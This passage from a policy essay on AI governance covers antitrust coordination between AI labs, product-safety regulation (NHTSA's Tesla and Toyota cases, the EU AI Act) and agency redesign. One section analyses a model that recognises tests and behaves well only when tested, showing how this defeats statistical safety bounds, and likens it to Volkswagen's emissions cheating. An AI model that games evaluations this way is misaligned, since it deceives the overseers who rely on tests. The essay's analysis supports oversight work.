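Amodei anticipated the problem in the essay, where he wrote that the government need not take part in discussions between laboratories but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since companies can already do some safety work together at little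 risk, while an agreement on timing is much riskier.

Supporters of a waiver argue that fear of a lawsuit is enough to deter cautious companies. Lawfare calls this effect dangerous in a market where competition already encourages developers to cut corners on safety, and suggests copying an existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's publicly released models but not their unreleased ones, possibly because of antitrust concerns. This is weak evidence, because neither company would want to show a rival its unreleased models even without antitrust law.

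Opponents suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that want both safety regulation and permission to agree on limits. The largest developers would gain from a slowdown that kept smaller rivals from catching up, although that does not make their safety concerns false.

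In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected answers from antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One preferred regulating developers before release, because the companies had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another feared that new technology would soon make an exemption written by Congress obsolete. At least one was open to an exemption, worried that explicit coordination without one would be a slippery slope.

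Companies currently have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, notes that the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on the subject in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them. The agencies were still working on new ones in July 2026. In the meantime, a company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue.

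A favourable letter from the department would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the department's view and normally receive three times their losses if they win. This is the best argument for an exemption rather than guidance. But existing statutes offer some protection. A 1984 law limits damages to actual losses for joint research projects that companies register with the government. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which does not expire, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Officials supervise the meetings, which is close to what Amodei requested, but the agreement would need a real connection with national defence.

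One of the Chamber's experts made a more basic objection, that weighing lost competition against other public benefits is beyond the agencies' "remit and expertise". Officials could approve the sharing of jailbreak reports without knowing exactly how dangerous a model is. But to approve a six-month delay, they would have to decide whether six months was justified, and nobody at the FTC or in the Justice Department's antitrust division has the job of testing frontier models. A statute that set the pace would avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since proposed legislation that includes such limits.

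## Applying the checks to product safety regulators

Unlike competition agencies, product safety agencies employ engineers who work out how a machine fails and what its maker should do about it. But these engineers learned their methods on brakes, toys and pacemakers, and a general-purpose model differs from those products in ways that affect testing and repair.

### What safety engineers assume

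In June 2026 NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, closed an investigation into about 376,000 Teslas whose power steering could fail. Quartz (2026) reports that owners had complained of heavy steering, that voltage irregularities and overstressed circuit board parts caused the problem, and that Tesla fixed it by sending the cars a software update.

Safety engineering worked there because four assumptions held. The product had a defined use, helping the driver turn the wheels. Engineers could list the loss of that help as a hazard before anyone built the car. They could estimate how often it happened by testing parts and counting complaints. Finally, the recall removed the fault.

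A general-purpose model has no defined use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's offices. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Anthropic improved the system, and it did much better in the same offices. The Wall Street Journal then tried the system at its own headquarters, with nearly the same task but different customers. There, the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

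A model's hazards are also hard to list in advance. Engineers normally go through a machine part by part, asking how each could fail and what would happen next. A model's parts are billions of numbers, and nobody assigned a function to any of them. Developers can still test for dangers they already have in mind, such as hacking or help with a biological weapon. These tests can miss hazards nobody anticipated, which probably included live fish in the case of the vending machine.

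A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everybody at once, which makes recalls seem easier for models than for cars. But it is hard to know whether the change removed the fault. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 blocked the reported jailbreak almost every time, but that result is little evidence of how the repair handles jailbreaks nobody had reported. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

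### How many clean tests are enough

The remaining assumption, that tests can estimate a failure rate, needs some arithmetic. Suppose a product fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers who have seen none can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run became unlikely, which usually means a chance below 5%. They solve

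(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, its maker needs 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the upper bound on the death rate after *n* miles would rise from about 3/*n* to roughly 4.7/*n*, and the maker would need about 435 million miles.

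By the same formula, a developer that wants to show that its model gives a dangerous answer less than once in 10 million requests needs about 30 million clean trials. That standard is not excessive, because a model that answered a billion requests a day could meet it and still give nearly 100 dangerous answers daily.

Computers can get through 30 million requests far sooner than cars can drive 275 million miles, although a person or another model has to judge the answers. The bigger problem is that the trials must be independent and resemble real use. If testers produce 30 million requests by rewording 1,000 basic ones, they may learn little more than they would from 1,000 trials, which, even with no failures, support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 3 in 1,000. Hackers also keep trying requests until they find one that works, so a low average failure rate offers limited protection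 against them.

The bound fails more seriously if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those, but gives a dangerous answer with probability *q* the rest of the time. The tests then measure (1 − *r*) × *q*, so *n* clean trials show only that *q* is below about 3/(*n* × (1 − *r*)). The table assumes 30 million clean trials and a model that never mistakes real use for a test.

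| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound on dangerous answers in real use |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million |
| 90% | 1 in 1 million |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 |
| All | No bound |

Testers rarely know *r*, so they don't know which row they are in, and more tests of the same kind will not tell them.

Product regulators have met this problem before. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. Investigators could look for the deception in the code because engineers had deliberately written it there. An AI model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending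 it, and nobody can yet read a model's parameters the way they can read a program. The nearest equivalent of the road measurements would be to sample what the model does for real customers, but this generally has to wait until release and requires the developer's records.

### Toyota and the engineers from NASA

NHTSA had trouble with software long before cars could steer themselves. In August 2009, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer and three members of his family died when their borrowed Lexus accelerated out of control near San Diego. A floor mat meant for another model had trapped the accelerator pedal. Over the following months, Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick.

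Many owners suspected a fault in the electronics connecting the pedal to the engine, but NHTSA was poorly equipped to check. Henry Waxman, who chaired the House committee investigating the matter, wrote in February 2010 that agency officials had told his staff that NHTSA employed no electrical or software engineers. The next month NHTSA asked NASA for help.

NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code and exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation to see whether it would disturb the throttle. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could cause the dangerous acceleration drivers described. They added that no one could prove such a complex system free of errors, so a fault could still exist even though they had not found one. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota responsible for a fatal crash after an expert witness described defects in the throttle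 software.

NHTSA fined Toyota $48.8 million in 2010, chiefly for delaying recalls. In 2014, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion over a Justice Department charge that it had misled customers about the mats and pedals. As in the Boeing case, the government found it easier to impose a heavy penalty for a company's statements about a danger than for the danger itself.

Borrowing NASA's engineers was a sensible way to make up for a lack of expertise, and it suited a system that stayed the same for the ten months they needed. But an AI developer may release several models in that time.

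### Autopilot and the inattentive driver

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must still watch the road. NHTSA first investigated it after a driver died in Florida in May 2016, and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. The agency reported that the crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla added automatic steering. Two years later a small consultancy, Quality Control Systems, obtained the data behind this figure and found that mileage was missing for most of the cars, and that the crash rate had risen among those with complete records.

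The agency opened a second investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. This time its staff did much better work. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. They also compared Autopilot with rival systems and found that Tesla combined unusually permissive automation with weak checks on the driver's attention.

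Drivers trusted Tesla's system too much, as Tesla could have foreseen, and NHTSA treated this as a safety defect even though no part of the car had broken. NHTSA read its mandate more broadly than the FTC read its own when it set aside the Rytr order. A regulator of frontier AI would need something like NHTSA's approach, although a distracted driver is quite different from a criminal who deliberately misuses a model.

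The remedy was less impressive. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) records that officials began raising their concerns with Tesla on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December, 28 months after the investigation had opened. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars and consisted of a software update that added warnings and controls. By April 2024 the agency had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. The agency therefore opened another inquiry into whether the recall was adequate.

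Official recall statistics do not show whether the cars' drivers now watch the road. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 of the cars as remedied by the end of 2025, or 98.8%. That would be an excellent result for a cracked brake part, but here it shows only that nearly all the cars received the update or didn't need it.

### Full Self-Driving in 2026

Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also handles city streets and junctions. Despite the name, a driver must supervise it. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021. In October 2024, NHTSA started investigating crashes in which sun glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras' view.

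In March 2026 the agency upgraded this to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents to examine. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD either gave no warning of poor camera performance or gave one just before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described gaps in its data that NHTSA believes could have led the company to under-report crashes.

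The number of cars under investigation rose from 2.4 million in October 2024 to 3.2 million in March 2026. NHTSA must complete this kind of analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Electrek reports that the analysis usually takes up to 18 months, which would mean finishing by September 2027. If NHTSA finds a defect and Tesla refuses to recall the cars, a panel considers whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

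The agency has several other inquiries into driving software:

| Subject | Vehicles | Reported incidents | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD running red lights or entering opposing lanes | 2,882,566 | 58, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries | Preliminary investigation opened October 2025 |
| Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | Four, with no crashes | Petition under review from October 2026 |
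| Waymo robotaxis and school buses | 2,895 | Most came after a software remedy | Review of the remedy opened by November 2026 |

Several of the traffic violations happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) notes that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. As with the repair to Fable 5, this may have fixed the known example but not the general fault. There is similar doubt about Waymo's software remedy. CBT News reports that the company finished it in November 2025 and that most of the incidents NHTSA is examining came later, though some of them may only reflect more driving. Still, remote updates seem to work better on a steering circuit than on learned driving behavior.

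NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns an allegation that the agency has not yet assessed. NHTSA does not pursue everything it investigates. In April 2026, it closed an inquiry into a feature that lets Tesla owners move their cars with a phone, after finding only minor property damage (Field, 2026, *NHTSA Closes Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature*).

NHTSA depends heavily on manufacturers for information. Since 2021 it has required them to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was on within the last 30 seconds. It does not routinely require mileage, as two senators complained in a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). NHTSA therefore cannot tell from the reports whether nine crashes in poor visibility happened over 100 million miles or a billion, a tenfold difference in the crash rate. The senators add that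 Tesla's public safety figures count a crash against FSD only if FSD was on within five seconds of impact, which could leave out crashes where the driver took over earlier than that but still too late to avoid a collision.

NHTSA can demand more once it has an investigation open. On 2 July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, the distance at which its cameras can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Judging by these questions, the agency has learned a lot since 2010. But its staff reportedly fell from 772 to about 555 in 2025, and the people it lost included several from its small office for vehicle automation.

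The public sees much less than NHTSA does. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a New Jersey road and killed Phillip Eastman, the driver of an oncoming car. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had told NHTSA its driver assistance was on, but details of the crash were redacted. The system being on does not establish that it caused the crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes redactions in two cases where Teslas had stopped in moving traffic. Eastman had never agreed to rely on Tesla's software, but NHTSA's mandate covers people like him as fully as it covers Tesla's customers.

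### Product safety law and fundamental rights in Europe

The European Union has gone further by applying the methods of product safety to harms that are not physical. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that rank job applicants or decide who gets into a school. Before selling such a system, the company must assess whether the system meets the requirements, much as a toy maker must do for its toys. National market surveillance authorities, which take unsafe products off the market, can then demand documents, order corrections or withdraw the system from sale. The Act gives them this role to protect fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety.

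Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit criticise this combination in *The EU AI Act* (2025). Product safety law keeps risks within limits that engineers can specify and test, and Almada and Petit argue that fundamental rights are hard to turn into such limits. If a system recommends 40% of male applicants and 30% of female ones, whether an employer may lawfully use it depends partly on whether the criteria are necessary for the job. The answer could differ between a fire service and a bank, so the seller cannot settle it for the product as a whole, and an inspector who usually checks household appliances is not well placed to settle it either.

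Defenders of the approach reply that technical standards make duties enforceable. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination may never learn how the system worked. If a standard requires the developer to test the system's results for men and women, keep records and let a human overrule the system, an inspector can check each of these without waiting for a victim to sue.

The reply is right about records and tests, which victims tend to lack. But officials and courts may treat a system that meets the standard as one that respects people's rights. The Act partly guards against this. It lets authorities act against a system that complies but still endangers fundamental rights, and it requires governments to make data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies responsible for overseeing systems that police use. However, developers of most high-risk systems, including those for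 hiring, assess their own compliance.

Autonomous agents make the approach even harder to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act's rules implicitly depend on a system having clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once it is in use. The Act also classifies most systems by intended use, so an agent that can do a very wide range of tasks may not count as high-risk. General-purpose models have separate rules under the European AI Office.

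Nobody has yet tested the high-risk rules in practice. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards meant to make them enforceable were late. In June 2026 the EU therefore postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. As of December 2026, the part of the Act that Almada and Petit criticise most directly has protected very few people.

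### Old safety rules that block useful AI

A poorly matched safety law can also stop something it should allow. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) give examples in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a centre partly funded by companies. Aviation rules require a pilot to hold a certificate and pass a medical examination, which makes no sense for software. One vehicle standard requires the driver to work the brakes with a foot control. A driverless car has no use for a pedal, and the standard does not cover whether the software will brake for a child.

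NHTSA can exempt vehicles that are at least as safe overall as compliant ones, normally up to 2,500 a year for each manufacturer. General Motors applied in January 2018 for a self-driving car based on its Chevrolet Bolt. The agency took 15 months to ask for public comments and had still not decided when the company withdrew its application in 2020. NHTSA did grant Nuro an exemption that year for a small delivery vehicle that carried no people, so the process can work. But the cap makes exemptions more useful for experiments than for commercial operations.

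Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab met every applicable standard, as American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began commercial service with it in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit the same day, partly to find out how much Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. The same outdated rules that held General Motors up for two years may have delayed Tesla very little, and they did not require a test of how well either car drives.

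Fruits and colleagues make a similar complaint about medical devices. The FDA's strictest approval process is designed for devices with a fixed design, such as pacemakers, and a significant change needs a new submission. Software that keeps learning from X-rays would need one repeatedly. This obstacle is real but smaller than it sounds. The agency has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, mostly through a quicker process for products similar to existing ones. In 2022 Congress also let it approve a maker's plan for future changes, though this helps much less when the maker cannot predict what the software will learn.

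Their remedy for cars is to replace rules about pedals with performance tests, such as whether a vehicle keeps its lane and avoids obstacles. That would be a clear improvement, but regulators would still have to decide how much evidence to demand. If they insisted on 275 million miles without a death, they would keep a safer car off the road for years. They could look at injuries instead. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches human drivers on that measure. But a car that is very good at avoiding ordinary collisions can still occasionally fail to detect a lorry across the road while travelling at full speed.

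## Step five: choose between repairing the old mandate and creating a new body

The vehicle safety agency wrote the rule that requires a foot brake, so it can change that rule by itself. Fixing most mismatches requires help from another agency, the president or Congress. A new agency costs a lot and may take years to become useful, so it makes sense to look first for the smallest change that would resolve the mismatch.

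### Five remedies

From least to most disruptive, the options are:

1. Add the harm to the agency's mandate. Congress amends the statute to cover it. This cures a law that does not reach the harm, but not low priority, because the new task usually starts as a secondary mission.
2. Require the agency to consult another one. The first agency keeps the decision, while the second supplies knowledge the first lacks and can make the harm harder to ignore.
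3. Name a lead agency. When several agencies have authority and each waits for the others, the president or Congress makes one of them responsible for the response. This helps with priority, but it gives the lead agency no new powers and only the knowledge that the others agree to share.
4. Transfer the task to a better-suited agency. This can cure low priority and lack of knowledge together, if such an agency exists.
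5. Create a single-purpose body. This is the surest cure for low priority, because the body has no other mission to prefer. Congress can also give it the right powers and staff, but they do not come automatically.

None of the five by itself fixes a power that applies at the wrong time. If an agency can act only after a sale, moving the same power to another agency doesn't let anyone act sooner. Congress has to create a new power, and it can give that power to an existing agency. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The FDA could seize it only because its maker had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it didn't. The following June, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and left the FDA in charge.

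The first remedy works better if Congress also gives the agency a reason to pursue the added work. In 1977 Congress banned American companies from bribing foreign officials and gave the SEC part of the enforcement work, though bribery had little to do with the agency's usual cases. Lee (2016) recounts in *Beyond Agency Core Mission* that the SEC pursued bribery with growing enthusiasm only from the 2000s. One explanation is that the agency discovered how impressive the results looked. Its bribery fines exceeded $600 million over 2013 and 2014.

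Lee therefore suggests that Congress attach a visible measure of success to a task the agency might neglect. For AI, the measure might be the number of days between a report of a jailbreak and a verified repair, although an agency judged on speed might accept poor repairs. Congress can also set a deadline, because judges seldom review an agency's failure to act but will often enforce a date in a statute.

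### Dam licences after 1986

The best evidence on consultation comes from hydropower. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses dams the federal government does not own, for up to 50 years. Dams can block migrating fish and leave stretches of river nearly dry. FERC already had a duty to consider such damage, but it focused on approving projects quickly, partly because the congressional committees overseeing it wanted it to.

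In 1986 Congress passed the Electric Consumers Protection Act, which required FERC to give "equal consideration" to energy conservation, fish and wildlife protection, recreation, and other environmental goals (quoted in Hydropower Reform Coalition's *Federal Power Act*). It also required FERC to ask federal and state fish and wildlife agencies for recommendations. FERC could reject a recommendation only if it conflicted with the commission's legal duties. It first had to try to settle the disagreement, then publish findings to support a refusal.

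In *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, J. R. DeShazo and Freeman (2005) tested whether this changed the licences. They compared licensing decisions from before and after the Act and analysed statistically how the environmental conditions in the licences related to the participation of fish and wildlife agencies. FERC consistently imposed more conditions after 1986, and the increase was associated with greater participation by those agencies. They argue that the outside agencies acted as lobbyists inside the government, bringing FERC information it had little interest in gathering, and that FERC now had to spend time on each refusal and justify it in writing.

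Two other studies support the claim that the law mattered. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (Moore, Maclin and Kershner, 2001) examined 933 recommendations for 72 projects that FERC relicensed between 1980 and 1996. It found that the 1986 Act substantially altered FERC's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect, which makes a change of president a less likely explanation for the result. *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process* (Kosnik) used nearly 500 licences from 1983 to 2005 and found that legislative and institutional constraints influenced FERC far more than anything else.

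The Act changed FERC's goals and the other agencies' leverage at the same time, so it is harder to separate the effects of the two changes. The leverage probably mattered more, since FERC had neglected an environmental duty when the other agencies lacked that leverage. But DeShazo and Freeman left lawsuits out of their analysis, and a federal appeals court had already ruled in 1984 that FERC must consider fish before relicensing a dam. The number of conditions also doesn't measure how many fish came back.

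The multitask model from step three suggests why outside pressure can work. In that step's example, if pressure from another agency doubled the credit for AI work, the AI team would grow from about 6 investigators to 20 without new hiring.

Consultation also has drawbacks. The law firm Marten Law's *Hydropower Relicensing Set to Triple Prompting Push for Reform* attributes delays to the number of statutes, the public participation process, and the involvement of up to eleven federal agencies along with states and tribes. The firm says owners of 41 hydropower facilities applied to surrender their licences over a decade, largely because of the time and expense. Only some of this comes from the 1986 Act; other laws let certain agencies impose conditions that FERC cannot reject.

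In 2005, Congress partly addressed the industry's complaints by letting participants challenge those mandatory conditions and propose alternatives. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Hydropower Relicensing* (2010) that participants had proposed 211 alternatives at 25 projects, and that the agencies had modified 140 conditions and removed nine. The agencies evidently had some room to compromise, but the figures do not show whether the original conditions were excessive or the new ones too weak.

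### Ways to make agencies work together

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) sort the tools for coordinating agencies into consultation, agreements between agencies, joint policymaking and White House review. Consultation ranges from an optional telephone call to a veto. The table gives the main drawback of each tool.

| Tool | What it requires | Main cost |
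|---|---|---|
| Optional consultation | Nothing; the agency may ask another for advice | Adds little, because agencies can usually talk anyway |
| Compulsory consultation | Asking before acting | Takes time, and the agency may still ignore the advice |
| Public response | Publishing the advice and an answer to it | Slower decisions, and more material for lawsuits |
| Default position | Following the advice unless it conflicts with the agency's legal duties | Turns one agency's decision into a negotiation |
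| Concurrence | Getting the other agency's approval | Either agency can block action |
| Written agreement | Keeping promises about tasks or shared information | Courts generally cannot enforce it, and outsiders may not know it exists |
| Joint rule | Writing a single rule together | Both staffs must agree on the details and defend them |
| White House review | Sending important rules to the president's staff | Uses up the president's attention, so it works best on a few priorities |

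FERC's duty towards the fish and wildlife agencies is a default position. Agencies can also make written agreements. Under a 1954 agreement between the FDA and the FTC, for example, only one of them would normally take enforcement action over a prescription drug advertisement. This prevents duplication but removes some of the insurance that a second agency provides.

*When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* points out that most policymaking between agencies happens without a formal requirement. Compulsory tools matter when agencies would rather not cooperate. But Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that coordination ordered by statute may blur lines of responsibility within the executive branch and interfere with the president's role in running it.

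A veto deserves particular caution because, as Biber (2012) observes in *The More the Merrier*, an interest group can stop an activity by capturing the one agency that holds a veto over it. If two agencies can each act without the other, the group has to capture both. For example, if an agency needed the Commerce Department's consent to restrict an AI model, a developer could block the restriction by persuading the Commerce Department alone. The developer would have to persuade both if each could restrict the model independently.

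Compulsory consultation with a public response would suit competition agencies reviewing safety agreements between AI developers. Officials could ask the Commerce Department's testing centre whether a proposed six-month delay had a technical justification, then publish their response to its advice. But the centre has very few staff, and it could not give useful advice about a model it had not been able to test.

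### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress tends to create new agencies after a disaster or a scandal, when it is also willing to provide money and powers. Improvements that follow may have little to do with the new structure. A fair comparison is between the new agency and what the old one would have done with the same money and powers.

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and regulated their safety. By the early 1970s critics, including some scientists at its own laboratories, thought it was playing down safety problems to protect the industry. Congress voted in October 1974 to split the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, while research and promotion went to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

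The split took promotion out of the regulator's job, but the NRC kept much of the old staff and most of the old rules. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. The agency then tightened operator training and emergency planning, and placed inspectors at every plant. The accident and the public alarm it caused explain these changes better than the split does, although an agency that still promoted nuclear power might have resisted them more.

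Later critics had the opposite complaint, that the NRC was too slow. It approved no construction of new power reactors between 1978 and 2012. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for certification at the end of 2016 and waited six years for it. A regulator whose only mission is safety takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for cheap or clean electricity, so it has little reason to approve reactors quickly.

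That criticism is only partly fair. Utilities had begun cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The NRC could also be lenient. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection, and workers later found that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's finances had influenced the decision.

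In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which gave the NRC a year to revise its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" civilian nuclear energy. The NRC (2025) announced the new statement that January. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* compares it with the old one, which referred to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. In the new statement, the agency protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

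Fifty years after the split, Congress had thus restored a weak form of the goal it had taken from the regulator. It was careful not to go further. According to an NRC paper, Congress did not change the 1974 Act or the agency's historical role as a regulator that does not promote the industry. The effect of the new wording will be hard to measure because, in May 2025, Trump also ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

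### Moving airport security out of the FAA

Before September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the rules for screening airline passengers, but the airlines ran the checkpoints and usually hired the cheapest contractor. Congress's auditors found that turnover among screeners at 19 large airports averaged 126% a year in 1998 and 1999. In 1996 Congress had told the FAA to start certifying screening companies, but five years later the agency had still not finished the rule for doing so. Its staff were chiefly responsible for safe flying, and strict screening would have added costs and delays for the airlines they dealt with every day.

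Sixty-nine days after the September 11 attacks, on 19 November 2001, President George W. Bush signed a law creating the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The TSA had a year to put federal screeners at more than 400 airports, and it met the deadline by hiring more than 50,000 people. It moved into the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003.

The new structure put one agency in charge of security and let it run the checkpoints itself, without relying on airlines that wanted to save money. But Congress also paid for better wages, more training and machines to scan every checked bag. An experiment in the same law helps separate these effects. At five airports, private companies kept doing the screening under TSA supervision and paid their screeners at least as much as federal screeners earned. A 2004 evaluation found that they performed about as well as the federal staff, so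 public employment seems to have mattered less than pay and standards. The experiment cannot show whether the FAA would have enforced those standards equally well, because the TSA supervised both groups.

Good screening might not have prevented the September 11 attacks, since the rules at the time allowed passengers to carry small knives. The old agency, the FAA, also acted quickly on another weakness once the danger was obvious, ordering airlines to install stronger cockpit doors by April 2003. Having a single mission did not guarantee good results at the TSA either. In tests that became public in 2015, undercover investigators got prohibited items past its screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

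The Department of Homeland Security shows the risks of large mergers. Freeman and Rossi point out that it combined functions from more than forty agencies, which continued to dispute who handled what inside the new department. They doubt that Congress could have passed such a reorganisation without a national emergency, because its committees dislike losing agencies they oversee.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

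Until 2011, seven federal agencies shared the job of protecting borrowers and bank customers, and most of them had other priorities. The Federal Reserve, for example, took fourteen years to issue broad mortgage rules. Under a law signed in July 2010, Congress moved most of the work to a single-purpose body, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which opened a year later.

With the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, regulators no longer had to balance consumer protection against setting interest rates or keeping banks sound. But Congress also gave the bureau power to examine mortgage companies and payday lenders that were not banks, which nobody in the federal government had done regularly. And it let the bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress for money each year.

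The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's main mortgage rule shows how easily a new agency can get credit for results that have other causes. Since January 2014, the rule has required lenders to check that borrowers can repay. Congress had written that requirement into the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act and set a deadline, and the Federal Reserve proposed a version of the rule in May 2011, before handing the work over to the bureau. The Federal Reserve would very likely have finished the rule itself.

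The new structure probably deserves more credit for the bureau's enforcement work. By early 2025 the CFPB counted roughly $20 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief for consumers, and about $5 billion in penalties. Some of that depended on its new powers, and nobody knows what the older agencies would have recovered with the same powers. The bureau could be slow. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2013 on the sales pressure at Wells Fargo, whose employees were opening accounts without customers' permission, and the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million in September 2016.

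Banks and many Republicans argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made credit more expensive and had too little supervision. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work. The bureau dropped many lawsuits, including one accusing Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest. In April it tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but a federal judge blocked the dismissals. In July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half.

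A president who opposes a single-purpose body can stop nearly all its work by appointing one hostile director. A consumer office inside the Federal Reserve would have been a less obvious target, although the Fed's leaders could have neglected it more quietly. The powers created by the 2010 law have lasted better than the organisation, because state attorneys general can still enforce some of the law's prohibitions.

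### From diagnosis to remedy

In all three cases, new powers, money or a deadline produced at least some of the improvement, and Congress could have given any of these to the old agency. The argument for a separate body is strongest when an agency's other goals conflict with the task and it has kept neglecting the task despite deadlines and outside pressure. The Minerals Management Service, whose leasing and safety work conflicted, at least partly fits this description.

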